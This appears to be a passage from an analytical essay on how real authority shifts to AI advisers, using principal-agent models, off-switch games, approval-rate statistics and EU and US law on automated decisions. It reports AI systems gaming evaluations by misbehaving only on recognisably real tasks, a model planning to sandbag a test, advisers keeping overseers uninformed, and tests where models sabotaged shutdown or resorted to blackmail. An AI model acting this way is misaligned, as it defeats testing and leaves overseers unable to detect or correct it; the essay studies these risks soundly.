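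The results are worse if the assistant can sometimes tell that a task is real. Suppose that 1 per cent of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, such as a detail no tester could have invented, and that nothing in the tests shows whether they are tests or real tasks. The assistant can then adopt a strategy of misbehaving only on tasks with such a sign. It passes every test and introduces about 100 flaws, ten times as many as before, and adding more tests does not reduce that number. With 1,000 tests, this strategy is the assistant's best choice whenever more than about one real task in 1,000 contains such a sign.

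Signs that appear only in tests are less of a problem. If most tests are recognisable, an assistant that sees no sign will conclude that the task is probably real and may misbehave. The company can then catch it with any test that looks real, so more tests help. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough tests, the principal can screen out misaligned systems despite partial clues, as long as every clue the AI might see in real use also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test.

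Language models were already looking for such clues by early 2025. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7 on a biology test whose instructions said that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that the real test was whether it would do so, and submitted correct answers.

Even a test that looks entirely real exposes only misbehaviour that the tester can recognise. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that can do some harm in a way the company cannot distinguish from good behaviour. A misaligned assistant would always prefer doing such harm to behaving well, and no number of tests would reveal it.

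## How real authority moves to whoever holds the information

A bank chooses to delegate, set caps and run tests, but control can also pass to its lending tool without any change in the bank's rules. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's choice, but she won't if he knows much more than she does and their goals are not too far apart. Companies work this way at several levels. Shareholders have little control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' projects.

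### Why she checks a better adviser less

Suppose a borrower could take one of several loan packages, which differ in size, term and collateral. The packages look alike until someone studies the file, and at least one would be a disaster, so nobody picks one at random. The manager's favourite package is worth B to her. The adviser's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, the congruence parameter, is above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest case, only two packages are worth considering. With probability α, the manager and the adviser favour the same one. Otherwise, the adviser's favourite is worth nothing to the manager.

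By studying the file, the manager learns all the payoffs with probability E, at a cost g_P(E) that rises with E. The adviser learns them with probability e, at a cost g_A(e). If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the adviser is informed, he recommends his, and she approves it because αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, there is no loan. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E).

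The adviser gets a benefit b from his own favourite and βb from hers. Each side increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

The right-hand sides are marginal costs. In the first condition, the manager gets B if she knows the payoffs and αeB on average if she approves whatever the adviser proposes. The gap shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed or his aims move closer to hers. In the second condition, the adviser's knowledge benefits him only when the manager is uninformed, so he makes less effort the more she checks.

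Take B = 1, α = 0.8 and a checking cost of 0.625E². Then E = (1 − 0.8e)/1.25.

| Adviser's chance of knowing, e | Manager's chance of knowing, E | Decisions the adviser controls, e(1 − E) | Manager's payoff | Part of it due to checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

The manager has the same right to decide in every row. Her payoff rises as she checks less, so she isn't being careless. But in the case with two candidates, the share of all decisions in which she approves a worthless package rises from 5 to 14 to 17 per cent.

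In the cheap-talk model she could protect herself by discounting the tool's figure. Here the adviser names a package instead of a figure, so she can't adjust his advice for bias. Even if she knows exactly how biased he is, his favourite is still her best available choice.

A decision-maker has more power when her adviser's information is hard, meaning that he can prove it. Aghion and Tirole give an example with three serious candidates, one of which would lose her money. If the information is hard, she can refuse to approve anything until the adviser has ruled that candidate out. She still ends up approving his choice from the other two.

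### What else weakens her control

Even if the adviser gets no better, other changes can shift control to him, the simplest being overload. Suppose the manager oversees ten advisers like the one with e = 0.9, and the burden on her depends on her total amount of checking. The same total, 0.224, now has to cover ten files, so she has only a 2 per cent chance of being informed about each, and the advisers control 88 per cent of the decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) raises a similar possibility for AI under the heading "Inattention and Real Machine Authority", suggesting that human judgement may get worse as a person has to monitor more situations.

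Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the manager can study a proposal only after it arrives, and each week of study delays a project that will earn money until a fixed date. With α = 0.8, a week's delay costs her 0.8 of a week's best profit. If she finds the right answer, she gains 0.2 of that profit for every remaining week. If the study takes a week on average and is equally likely to succeed at any moment, she should start it only if the project has more than four weeks to run, and otherwise sign at once.

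Having several superiors can weaken checking because each hopes another will do it. If two equal owners split the profit in the example with e = 0.9, each is informed 10 per cent of the time and at least one is informed 19 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a single owner. Aghion and Tirole note that the effect can reverse if the difficulty of checking rises steeply enough as one person does more of it, because several people can then each do a little easily. The effect is also unclear when the superiors want different things, because each has more reason to check for herself but the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

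Performance pay increases the agent's real authority in two ways. He works harder, so he more often has something to propose, and the principal has less reason to check because she keeps less of the profit. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s left its established businesses to managers on strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in high-tech businesses, where good incentives were harder to design.

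A superior may also build a reputation for overruling an agent only on important matters. This differs from rubber-stamping because she knows what she is letting through. It also makes real authority harder to measure, since few reversals could mean that she is tolerant or uninformed. They could even mean that she is firmly in control, because an agent who expects a refusal will not make the proposal.

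### When less checking pays

A manager can benefit from losing control if it makes the agent work harder, which Aghion and Tirole call the initiative effect. Let b = 1 and let learning cost the agent e²/2, so that he chooses e = 1 − E. With the original checking cost, the manager is informed 44 per cent of the time and the agent 56 per cent, and her payoff is 0.57. If her checking cost rises to E², she is informed only 17 per cent of the time. The agent then expects her to overrule him less often, so he works harder and is informed 83 per cent of the time. Her payoff rises to 0.69, even though the only change is that checking is harder for her.

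She could not get this result by promising to check less, because she would want to check the agent's work once he had done it. Being too busy to check makes the promise credible. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm is always overloaded, in the sense that the last subordinate it hires would lose it money if hiring him did not lead the others to work harder.

Formal delegation would do even better in this example. If her favourite package is worth 0.8 to the agent, giving him the right to decide leads him to learn the payoffs every time, and she gets 0.80. (This is an extreme case, because under Aghion and Tirole's own assumptions certainty would take too much effort to reach.) Delegation helps here by giving the agent a reason to learn the payoffs, whereas in Dessein's model it kept him from garbling what he already knew.

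The results are different if the agent's effort doesn't depend on what the manager does. With e fixed at 0.9, raising her checking cost to E² lowers her payoff from 0.75 to 0.74, and formal delegation at the original cost lowers it to 0.72. The right to decide matters only when both sides know the payoffs, and in that case she does better by choosing for herself.

A human agent may work harder for a principal who checks his ideas. In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, Orzach and Quist (2024) note that Apple's designers often said Steve Jobs's interventions motivated them, although he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. In their model, the agent finds an idea without knowing whether it is good, and the principal can investigate it. Suppose 60 per cent of ideas gain both sides 1, 30 per cent cost both sides 1, and 10 per cent gain the agent 1 at the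 principal's expense. If she approves everything, an idea is worth 0.4 to the agent on average. If she investigates fully and approves only what is good for her, it is worth 0.6, so he has more reason to look for ideas. If instead 10 per cent of ideas cost both sides 1 and 30 per cent gain the agent 1 at her expense, an idea is worth 0.8 to him without investigation and 0.6 with it, so investigation gives him less reason to look.

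### Which case fits an AI

For most AI advisers, fixed effort seems closer to the truth. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, observe that AI systems have no significant effort costs beyond the fixed cost of developing them. A lending tool reads the whole file whether or not the manager is likely to overrule it. If its effort is fixed, the manager's overload is a loss to the bank, which gets no extra initiative from the tool in return.

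The vendor might still invest less in a tool whose recommendations customers often ignore, which would bring back the initiative effect. But checking by customers could also lead the vendor to put more effort into the tool. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes the agent behave better. Invented figures in a loan memo look more like the problem in the monitoring models, so a vendor whose customers catch them has a reason to fix the tool.

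Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the model to strongly strategic AI, the kind that might resist correction. They conclude that such a system's behaviour may depend on what it believes the human knows. An off switch threatens the system's plans only if the person who controls the switch has the information to use it. Designers therefore face a trade-off between giving people enough information for meaningful oversight and limiting how that information affects the system's performance. They ask whether people could have information about a system's performance that the system ignores, but leave the question open.

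An AI adviser might also have a reason to keep people uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can make checking easier for his superior by sharing what he knows beforehand. He gets βb if she becomes informed and expects eb if she doesn't, where e is the probability that he knows the answer. He therefore prefers to keep her uninformed whenever e is greater than β. With β = 0.8, an adviser that knows the answer half the time would help the manager check, while one that knows it 99 per cent of the time would not. A subordinate with formal authority has no such reason for secrecy, because his superior can't overrule him. The adviser doesn't need to desire power to behave this way; it only needs to anticipate what the manager will do with the information. The language models in the earlier cheap-talk experiments mostly did not do this.

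*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interest in gaining authority, so actual control, where it differs from formal control, passes to whoever designs and configures the agent. This fits a lending tool whose bias comes from its vendor, but it fits less well with tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism or resorted to blackmail.

### When the person stops learning

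People who work with an AI still choose how hard to work, even if the AI's own effort is fixed. Athey and colleagues rework Aghion and Tirole's model with an AI that finds the principal's best option with probability E at no extra cost. The human agent, say a loan analyst, has his own preferences and decides how hard to study the file. If the AI makes the final decision, the analyst's work counts only when the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives him less reason to work. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

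In the worked example, with b = 1 and a learning cost of e²/2, the analyst chooses e = 1 − E. With α = 0.8 and B = 1, the bank gets 0.80 without an AI. An AI that finds the answer 37.5 per cent of the time reduces this to 0.69, because it doesn't fully make up for the analyst's reduced effort. The bank gains from giving the AI the decision only if the AI finds the answer more than 75 per cent of the time. If the analyst keeps the decision, the threshold is 80 per cent.

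The example is generous to the analyst because he always finds the answer when he works alone. Athey and colleagues also prove that a better AI always helps the principal if the human's aims are far enough from hers, or if his effort does not respond too strongly to the AI's reliability. If it does, she may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows. She might even choose one whose recommendations the analyst particularly dislikes, so that he studies the file to avoid them.

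There is a similar side effect on the credit manager's own checking. In the earlier example, without a tool, she would choose E = 0.8, making decisions worth 0.80 to the bank and putting in checking effort equivalent to 0.40. With a tool that knows the answer 90 per cent of the time, the decisions are worth 0.78 and her checking effort falls to 0.03. The tool leaves her far better off, but a bank that cares only about the quality of its loans is slightly worse off.

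Advice can do this even if it is never wrong and the adviser has no bias. In an example from *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), a treatment is worth 3 to the 10 per cent of patients who are severely ill, 1 to the 30 per cent who are mildly ill, and −3 to the remaining 60 per cent. Without AI, the doctor orders tests, and her decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient. An AI then identifies every severe case correctly. She treats those patients but neither tests nor treats the rest, because the treatment would harm two thirds of them and finding the others is no longer worth the effort of testing. The average value of her decisions falls by 17.6 per cent, to 0.30.

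The doctor herself gains, since her payoff after the cost of testing rises from 0.12 to 0.30. Whether the AI did harm depends on whether that cost should count. Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't make decisions worse in this way when there are only two possible states. With three or more, advice can settle one question and remove the reason to investigate another.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the output. In its illustrative settings, a worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. If the task takes the worker 4 units of effort, doing it himself is worth 0.5 to him and passing on the AI's output unchecked is worth 3.1. A worker who is bad at spotting errors therefore passes the output on unchecked, and the value to his employer falls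 from 6.3, had he done the task himself, to 4.9. A colleague who is five times as good at spotting errors hands the task over but checks the output. She succeeds 79 per cent of the time, and the employer gets 8.1.

Huang and colleagues find that workers switch abruptly between these ways of working, so a small difference in skill or in the AI's quality can end someone's manual work altogether. Improving the AI can therefore make some workers less valuable to their employer. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues assume laziness or misplaced trust. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) makes the same point about people who know that they are more accurate than the AI: they may still accept its answer if the improvement isn't worth the effort. (How people actually behave when they approve AI recommendations is a separate, empirical question.)

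Over time, people may lose the knowledge they would need to start checking the advice again. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which a person who works something out for herself also adds a little to what the community knows. Good personal advice from an AI reduces the effort people put into working things out. If it reduces that effort enough and its accuracy passes a certain threshold, shared knowledge in the model can eventually vanish, even though the advice stays good. Welfare is then highest when the advice is less accurate than it could be.

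### Control through the menu of options

So far, a principal who becomes informed gets her own way, but that is less certain if the adviser also draws up the list of options. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority chooses which of the payoffs it has learned to report. Suppose a company deserves $500,000, the tool's target is $600,000, and the only options in the memo are $600,000 and $800,000. Even if the manager works out the right amount, the closest option is the tool's target. She has the right to ask for a third option, but she has to think of it, and the form may have no field for it.

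Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. Park describes "stacked delegation", in which the organisation delegates to the system, but the vendor has already limited what the system will recommend, through training that the organisation can neither see nor renegotiate.

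To measure those boundaries, Park gave four models 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing while monitoring the contamination or halt production to find the source. One option in each dilemma fitted the values that vendors train into their models, such as safety and honesty, and the other favoured profit or efficiency. Park then added pressure to choose profit or efficiency, for example by saying the company would go bankrupt within months without savings. Each model answered 50 times under each condition.

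| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the vendor-aligned option | Cases in which pressure reversed that majority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| The same model after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Pressure never reversed the two commercial models' recommendations on physical safety or honesty. The models differed most on harm to third parties, where pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendation in 78 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 11 per cent. A bank that changes vendors may therefore change which trade-offs its tool will consider.

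In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cost cuts and plant relocations. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 28 and 42 per cent. The training mostly changed which groups ranked highest and made the rankings hardly more even overall.

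Park's experiments measure how far a model's recommendation will move, not how much authority the model has. No managers took part, so the experiments don't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. The prompts also supplied both options, so the models never decided which options to consider. Refusing to switch isn't necessarily a fault, since a looming bankruptcy is a poor reason to ignore rising contamination. The untrained Llama model's flexibility may also mean little, because it chose the two options almost equally often at the start, so a small push could change which one it chose more often.

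Restricting people's options can also improve their decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI scored the burning tiles, and players could choose only those that scored close enough to the best. Players restricted in this way did about 30 per cent better than people playing without the AI and over 2 per cent better than the AI alone.

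The players and the AI had the same goal, and Straitouri and colleagues designed a method for finding the menu size that gives players the highest scores. A lending tool's menu might instead reflect the vendor's interest in larger loans. The manager could then reject every option she was shown and never see the one she would have chosen.

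## When following advice amounts to delegating

In effective delegation, the principal keeps formal authority, but the outcome in every or nearly every state is the one the adviser would have chosen alone. Who signs the decision and how often the principal agrees with the adviser don't matter. A manager who accepts the lending tool's biased figures at face value has therefore effectively delegated to it. A manager who faithfully follows a strategic tool's "small" and "large" memos has not, because the tool would have chosen a different amount for almost every company.

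Real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, comes in degrees, and effective delegation is the far end of that scale.

### Decisions with two options

Following advice most easily amounts to delegating when the principal can only approve or reject. Suppose a bank manager uses an AI tool to assess loan applications, whose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager would approve anything above 0.6 and the tool anything above 0.5, but only the tool can see the quality. It recommends every application above 0.5. These have an average quality of 0.75, so she approves them. The others average 0.25, so she rejects them. The bank therefore makes the same loans that the tool would have made alone. She knows that a tenth of all applications lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and she would reject them if she could identify them.

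She is right to follow the tool. If approving an application is worth its quality minus 0.6 to her, following the tool gains her 0.075 per application on average. She would gain nothing by rejecting everything, and only 0.08 if she could see the quality herself. Yet her standards don't affect which loans she approves as long as her threshold is between 0.25 and 0.75. If the bank told her to raise it from 0.6 to 0.7, or to lower it to 0.3, she would approve the same applications. She would reject everything if her threshold were above 0.75, and approve everything if it were below 0.25.

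Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, prove the same result for projects that are either good or bad, with an agent who sees an imperfect signal of a project's type. Whenever an uninformed principal can learn anything from his advice, listening leads to the same decisions as delegating. When his bias is too large for her to learn anything, she should keep the decision. In the loan example, she stops listening if the tool's quality threshold for approval is below 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, for instance, the recommended applications have an average quality of only 0.55, so she rejects them all. If she delegated to that tool, she would lose 0.045 per application.

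This differs from Dessein's result, in which delegating is better than listening because a strategic adviser gives imprecise figures. A tool that recommends loan amounts can always recommend a little more, but one that recommends approval has no stronger recommendation to make, so being vague would gain it nothing. The manager gets all the information she can use, but the decision is biased.

A vendor whose tool is too biased to be believed has a reason to reduce the bias, but only enough for the manager to follow its advice. Garfagnini and colleagues show that such an agent, if he could commit to a milder bias in advance, would choose the largest one the principal would accept. The vendor of the tool with a threshold of 0.1 would therefore set it to recommend every application above 0.2. The recommended applications would then average exactly 0.6, and the manager would be just willing to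 approve them all. She would always follow the tool's recommendations but gain nothing from them.

### When the principal has information of her own

The equivalence no longer holds once the principal knows something the adviser doesn't. In the second half of their paper, Garfagnini and colleagues give each side its own signal, a score s between 0 and 1. Good projects tend to score high and bad ones low (the densities are 2s and 2(1 − s)). Suppose 40 per cent of projects are good. Each side loses 1 from a bad project, while a good one gives the principal 1 and the adviser 1.5. If each decided from one score alone, the principal would accept projects scoring at least 0.6 and the adviser those scoring at least 0.5, as in the loan example.

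When both of them have scores, she follows his recommendation only if her own score is between about 0.42 and 0.87. Below that range she rejects the project whatever he recommends, and above it she accepts. The agent responds by lowering his standard, recommending acceptance when his own score is at least 0.35. He does this because his advice matters only when her score is within that range, which in this example is mildly good news about the project.

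| Arrangement when both sides have a score | Principal's average payoff per project |
|---|---|
| She always delegates | 0.150 |
| She decides alone | 0.160 |
| Both must vote to accept | 0.199 |
| She delegates only when her own score is inconclusive | 0.210 |
| She hears "accept" or "reject" and then decides | 0.210 |
| She hears one of three grades and then decides | 0.215 |

An uninformed principal would get 0.150 whether she listened or delegated. The informed principal here gets 40 per cent more by keeping the decision than by always delegating, and she rejects the agent's recommendation in 24 per cent of cases.

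The two equal rows reflect a second equivalence. Delegating only the doubtful cases produces the same decisions as listening to a yes-or-no recommendation in every case, because the agent uses the same cut-off in both. Listening does better only when the agent can send more than two messages, for example by grading projects as weak, fair or strong. A rule that requires both signatures does worse than either, because the agent can be careless when he knows nothing will pass without her vote.

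These results do not require the principal to be as expert as the agent, only that she knows something he doesn't. A credit manager who has met the borrower may qualify. One who knows only what is in the tool's memo does not. (Why principals with such a tool stop gathering information of their own is a matter of effort and cost, covered earlier.)

### When the recommendation suits both sides

Listening can also have the same result as delegating when the principal is free to choose any action. In *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2015), a car maker has an American and a European division. The American division runs a market study and recommends a design, and the European division decides what to build for both markets. Headquarters cares about both divisions equally and chooses how precisely the study measures tastes in each market.

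Suppose tastes vary equally on the two continents, with a correlation of 0.5. If the study measured only American tastes, but did so perfectly, the American division would want a design that matched them fully. The European division would want to move only half as far from the standard design, because American tastes are an imperfect guide to European ones. The European division would therefore discount the recommendation, and the Americans would have a reason to exaggerate.

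Headquarters can prevent this with a study that measures European tastes exactly but American tastes with considerable noise. With these numbers, the variance of the noise is 1.5 times that of the tastes. The Americans' best estimate of what their own customers want then depends heavily on the European data. The European division hears only the recommendation, and its best response is to follow it exactly. The firm therefore builds the same car whichever division has the right to decide.

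This works only if the two sides have no known conflict beforehand. The lending tool fails that condition because it has a known lean of $100,000. Someone who wants what is best for the two sides jointly must also control what the adviser learns. The mathematics assumes symmetric losses and variables that behave like normally distributed ones, so that best estimates are simple weighted averages.

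Deimen and Szalay connect their result to "uncertainty absorption", an older idea from the organisation theorists March and Simon. It happens when someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes it on without the evidence. March and Simon thought that whoever did this held the effective discretion, whatever the organisation chart implied. A tool that turns several years of correspondence into a recommended figure absorbs a great deal of uncertainty. In the car example this does no harm because headquarters shaped the evidence first, but a bank that buys a finished tool has had no such influence.

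### Sharing control of an off switch

An AI can also end up making decisions alone even when its interests don't conflict with the person's. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study an AI and a person who have the same goal but know different things. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either let it act or switch it off. In the original 2017 off-switch game, the person knew everything the AI knew, and a well-designed AI never had a reason to avoid being switched off.

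Garber and colleagues prove that if either the person or the AI knows everything the other knows, that party can make every decision without leaving either worse off, even if neither knows the full state. An AI in that position never needs to ask the person. If a manager and an AI share a goal and the manager has seen only the AI's own evidence, the manager's approval adds nothing.

The harder cases are those in which each side knows something the other doesn't. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI doesn't, but it knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero. Running it gives both sides these payoffs:

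| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before it runs the code. She refuses on version 1.0, where she expects an average of −1, and approves on version 2.0, where she expects +2. The overall average is 1.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields +3 or −1. When the AI asks, the human knows that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0, which yields 0, and approves on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average is 7/4, and no other pair of rules does as well. The AI bypasses her in half of all cases, including one in which she would have been right to refuse, but she still benefits. If the two could share everything they knew, they would average 2.

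It would be natural to expect the AI to ask more often if she knew more. A variant of the example has three equally likely versions and two kinds of code, A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to always ask. She refuses on 1.0 and 1.1, which she can't tell apart, and approves on 2.0, for an average of 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B. She then refuses on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0, which raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI always asked.

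Part of the reason is that she learns something from being asked for approval. Once the AI asks only about code B, she knows she is judging code B, and with the full version number she can block the one disastrous combination. Garber and colleagues find similar reversals elsewhere. An AI may ask less often when it knows less, and giving it one more message to send can take it from always asking to almost never asking. The reversals caused by better or worse information also occur when she infers nothing from being asked, so such inferences can't be the whole explanation.

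The model assumes that asking takes no time or effort, that the AI and the person interact only once, that the person is rational and, most importantly, that the two share a goal. An observer who saw an AI run code without asking could not tell whether it was following the best joint plan or bypassing a person who might refuse. The number of approval requests an AI sends and the share that the person approves are therefore poor evidence of who is in control.

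### Why approval rates prove little

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 of them are wrong, meaning that the principal would reject them if she knew the state. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 97 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 3 per cent at random also approves about 97 per cent, but on average she stops only 0.9 of the 30 wrong ones.

Let π be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong one, and f the chance that she stops a right one. The share she rejects is

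πd + (1 − π)f.

If π is 3 per cent, an approval rate of 97 per cent is compatible with any value of d from zero to one, given a suitable f. In practice nobody knows π either. The values in the last column of the table are based on a gain of 10 for each wrong recommendation stopped and a loss of 1 for each right one stopped.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones stopped, of 30 | Right ones stopped, of 970 | Approval rate | Value of the review |
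|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 97% | 300 |
| Catches half | 15 | 15 | 97% | 135 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.9 | 29.1 | 97% | −20 |

A reviewer who rejects advice at random is worse than no reviewer. A bank that set its staff a target for rejections, to prove that they were not rubber-stamping, could easily lead them to reject advice at random.

The example also shows a weakness in defining effective delegation by "nearly every state". The perfect reviewer leaves the adviser's choice standing in 97 per cent of cases, but nobody would call that delegation. A better test is d, the chance that the reviewer stops a recommendation when it is wrong by the principal's standards. The perfect reviewer changes the outcome in all such cases, while the random one changes it in 3 per cent of them.

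The share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer stops, d, must be read alongside the share of right ones she stops, f, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect d. Someone with no information about a recommendation is as likely to stop a right one as a wrong one, so d − f measures how well she tells them apart. For the uninformed manager who follows every recommendation, d and f are both zero. In Garfagnini and colleagues' model, the principal with her own score stops 66 per cent of the bad projects that the agent recommends and 17 per cent of the good ones.

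To estimate d, a bank needs cases with a known answer, such as wrong memos that it has planted among the real ones. Even 30 planted memos can be informative. A reviewer who catches one wrong memo in ten would miss all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time, so a manager who misses them all probably catches fewer than one in ten. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, because catching a misplaced decimal point doesn't show that a manager can catch a subtly generous valuation.

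A low d at the moment of approval doesn't rule out earlier control. In the veto example, the manager's right to refuse had already changed the proposals she approved. Deimen and Szalay retell a case from the 1950s in which the controller of a manufacturing company asked for a bid from a second consulting firm, chose the firm himself, and had his staff weigh the two bids against a list of criteria. The staff recommended the firm he had brought in, and he accepted. He remarked, "It was entirely their decision," but his approval doesn't show who really decided.

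A broader test would therefore cover the principal's influence at every stage. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, draw on philosophical work in which a system "tracks" a person's reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The manager with the 0.6 threshold fails this test, because moving her threshold to 0.7 would not change any loan decision. It also matters which reasons the system tracks, since a self-driving car may respond perfectly to every reason to brake or give way and still not respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

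Baum and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that act many times an hour, such as one that sorts and answers a research leader's correspondence. Approving each message would take up the time the agent was meant to save her, and periodically reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse. They propose that, before the agent starts, she set its rules, its values and the conditions under which it should refer matters to her. She would then inspect its work and revise the rules. With few approvals to count, d would be a poor measure of her control, but changing her rules should still change what the agent does.

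### How the law draws the line

European data protection law comes closest to a test based on outcomes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether this covered SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and weights secret. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

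The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also reasoned that people would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores and the lender generally could not. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it falls under an exception, such as the person's explicit consent, and comes with safeguards.

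The court's reasoning is close to the idea of effective delegation, because it looked past the lender's formal authority to what determined the outcome. The Law360 commentary *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering banks whose staff took part in decisions but nearly always followed the score. But that is a rate of agreement, and it has the same weakness as an approval rate. A bank that studied every file and independently concluded that low scorers could not repay would produce the same figures. To distinguish that bank from one that simply followed the score, a court would need to know what the bank did when the score was wrong.

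The word "solely" had long worried lawyers, as Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes. It might seem to let a company escape the rule by adding a person who clicks "approve". The European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 by adopting guidelines that require human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The reviewer who rejects 3 per cent at random would fail this test because she considers no data, but a conscientious manager who reads everything and still can't detect the tool's mistakes might well pass it.

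Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Baum and colleagues call a central safeguard, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The credit category covers individuals, so a tool that assessed only companies would fall outside it. Article 14 mainly concerns what overseers can do. Even if a bank gave its manager an override button, training and a warning about over-reliance, she might still stop almost none of the wrong recommendations.

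Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 14 in section 2, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay came partly from missing technical standards. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management. The draft on human oversight was among those still unfinished, so companies have no official standard for what effective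 oversight requires.

American constitutional law takes nearly the opposite approach to SCHUFA, at least for government agencies with private advisers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. A private non-profit company forecasts the fund's costs and adds up telecoms companies' forecasts of their own revenue. The FCC uses these figures to set the percentage of revenue that telecoms companies must pay, which was 25.2 per cent in early 2022. A campaign group, Consumers' Research, argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the forecasts and had in effect given a private company a public power.

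In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. The majority held it was enough that the recommendations could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". How often the agency revised the figures was irrelevant. On that test alone, both the reviewer who rejects at random and one who approves everything have full control.

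The majority did have a good reason to distrust the approval rate. Former FCC commissioners had told the court that the company shares its projections with the agency informally before submitting them, so the two may settle their disagreements in private. The company's job is also narrow, which may leave little to dispute. It does little more than add up revenue, and it calculates costs by applying the FCC's own rules on who qualifies for subsidies and how much they get.

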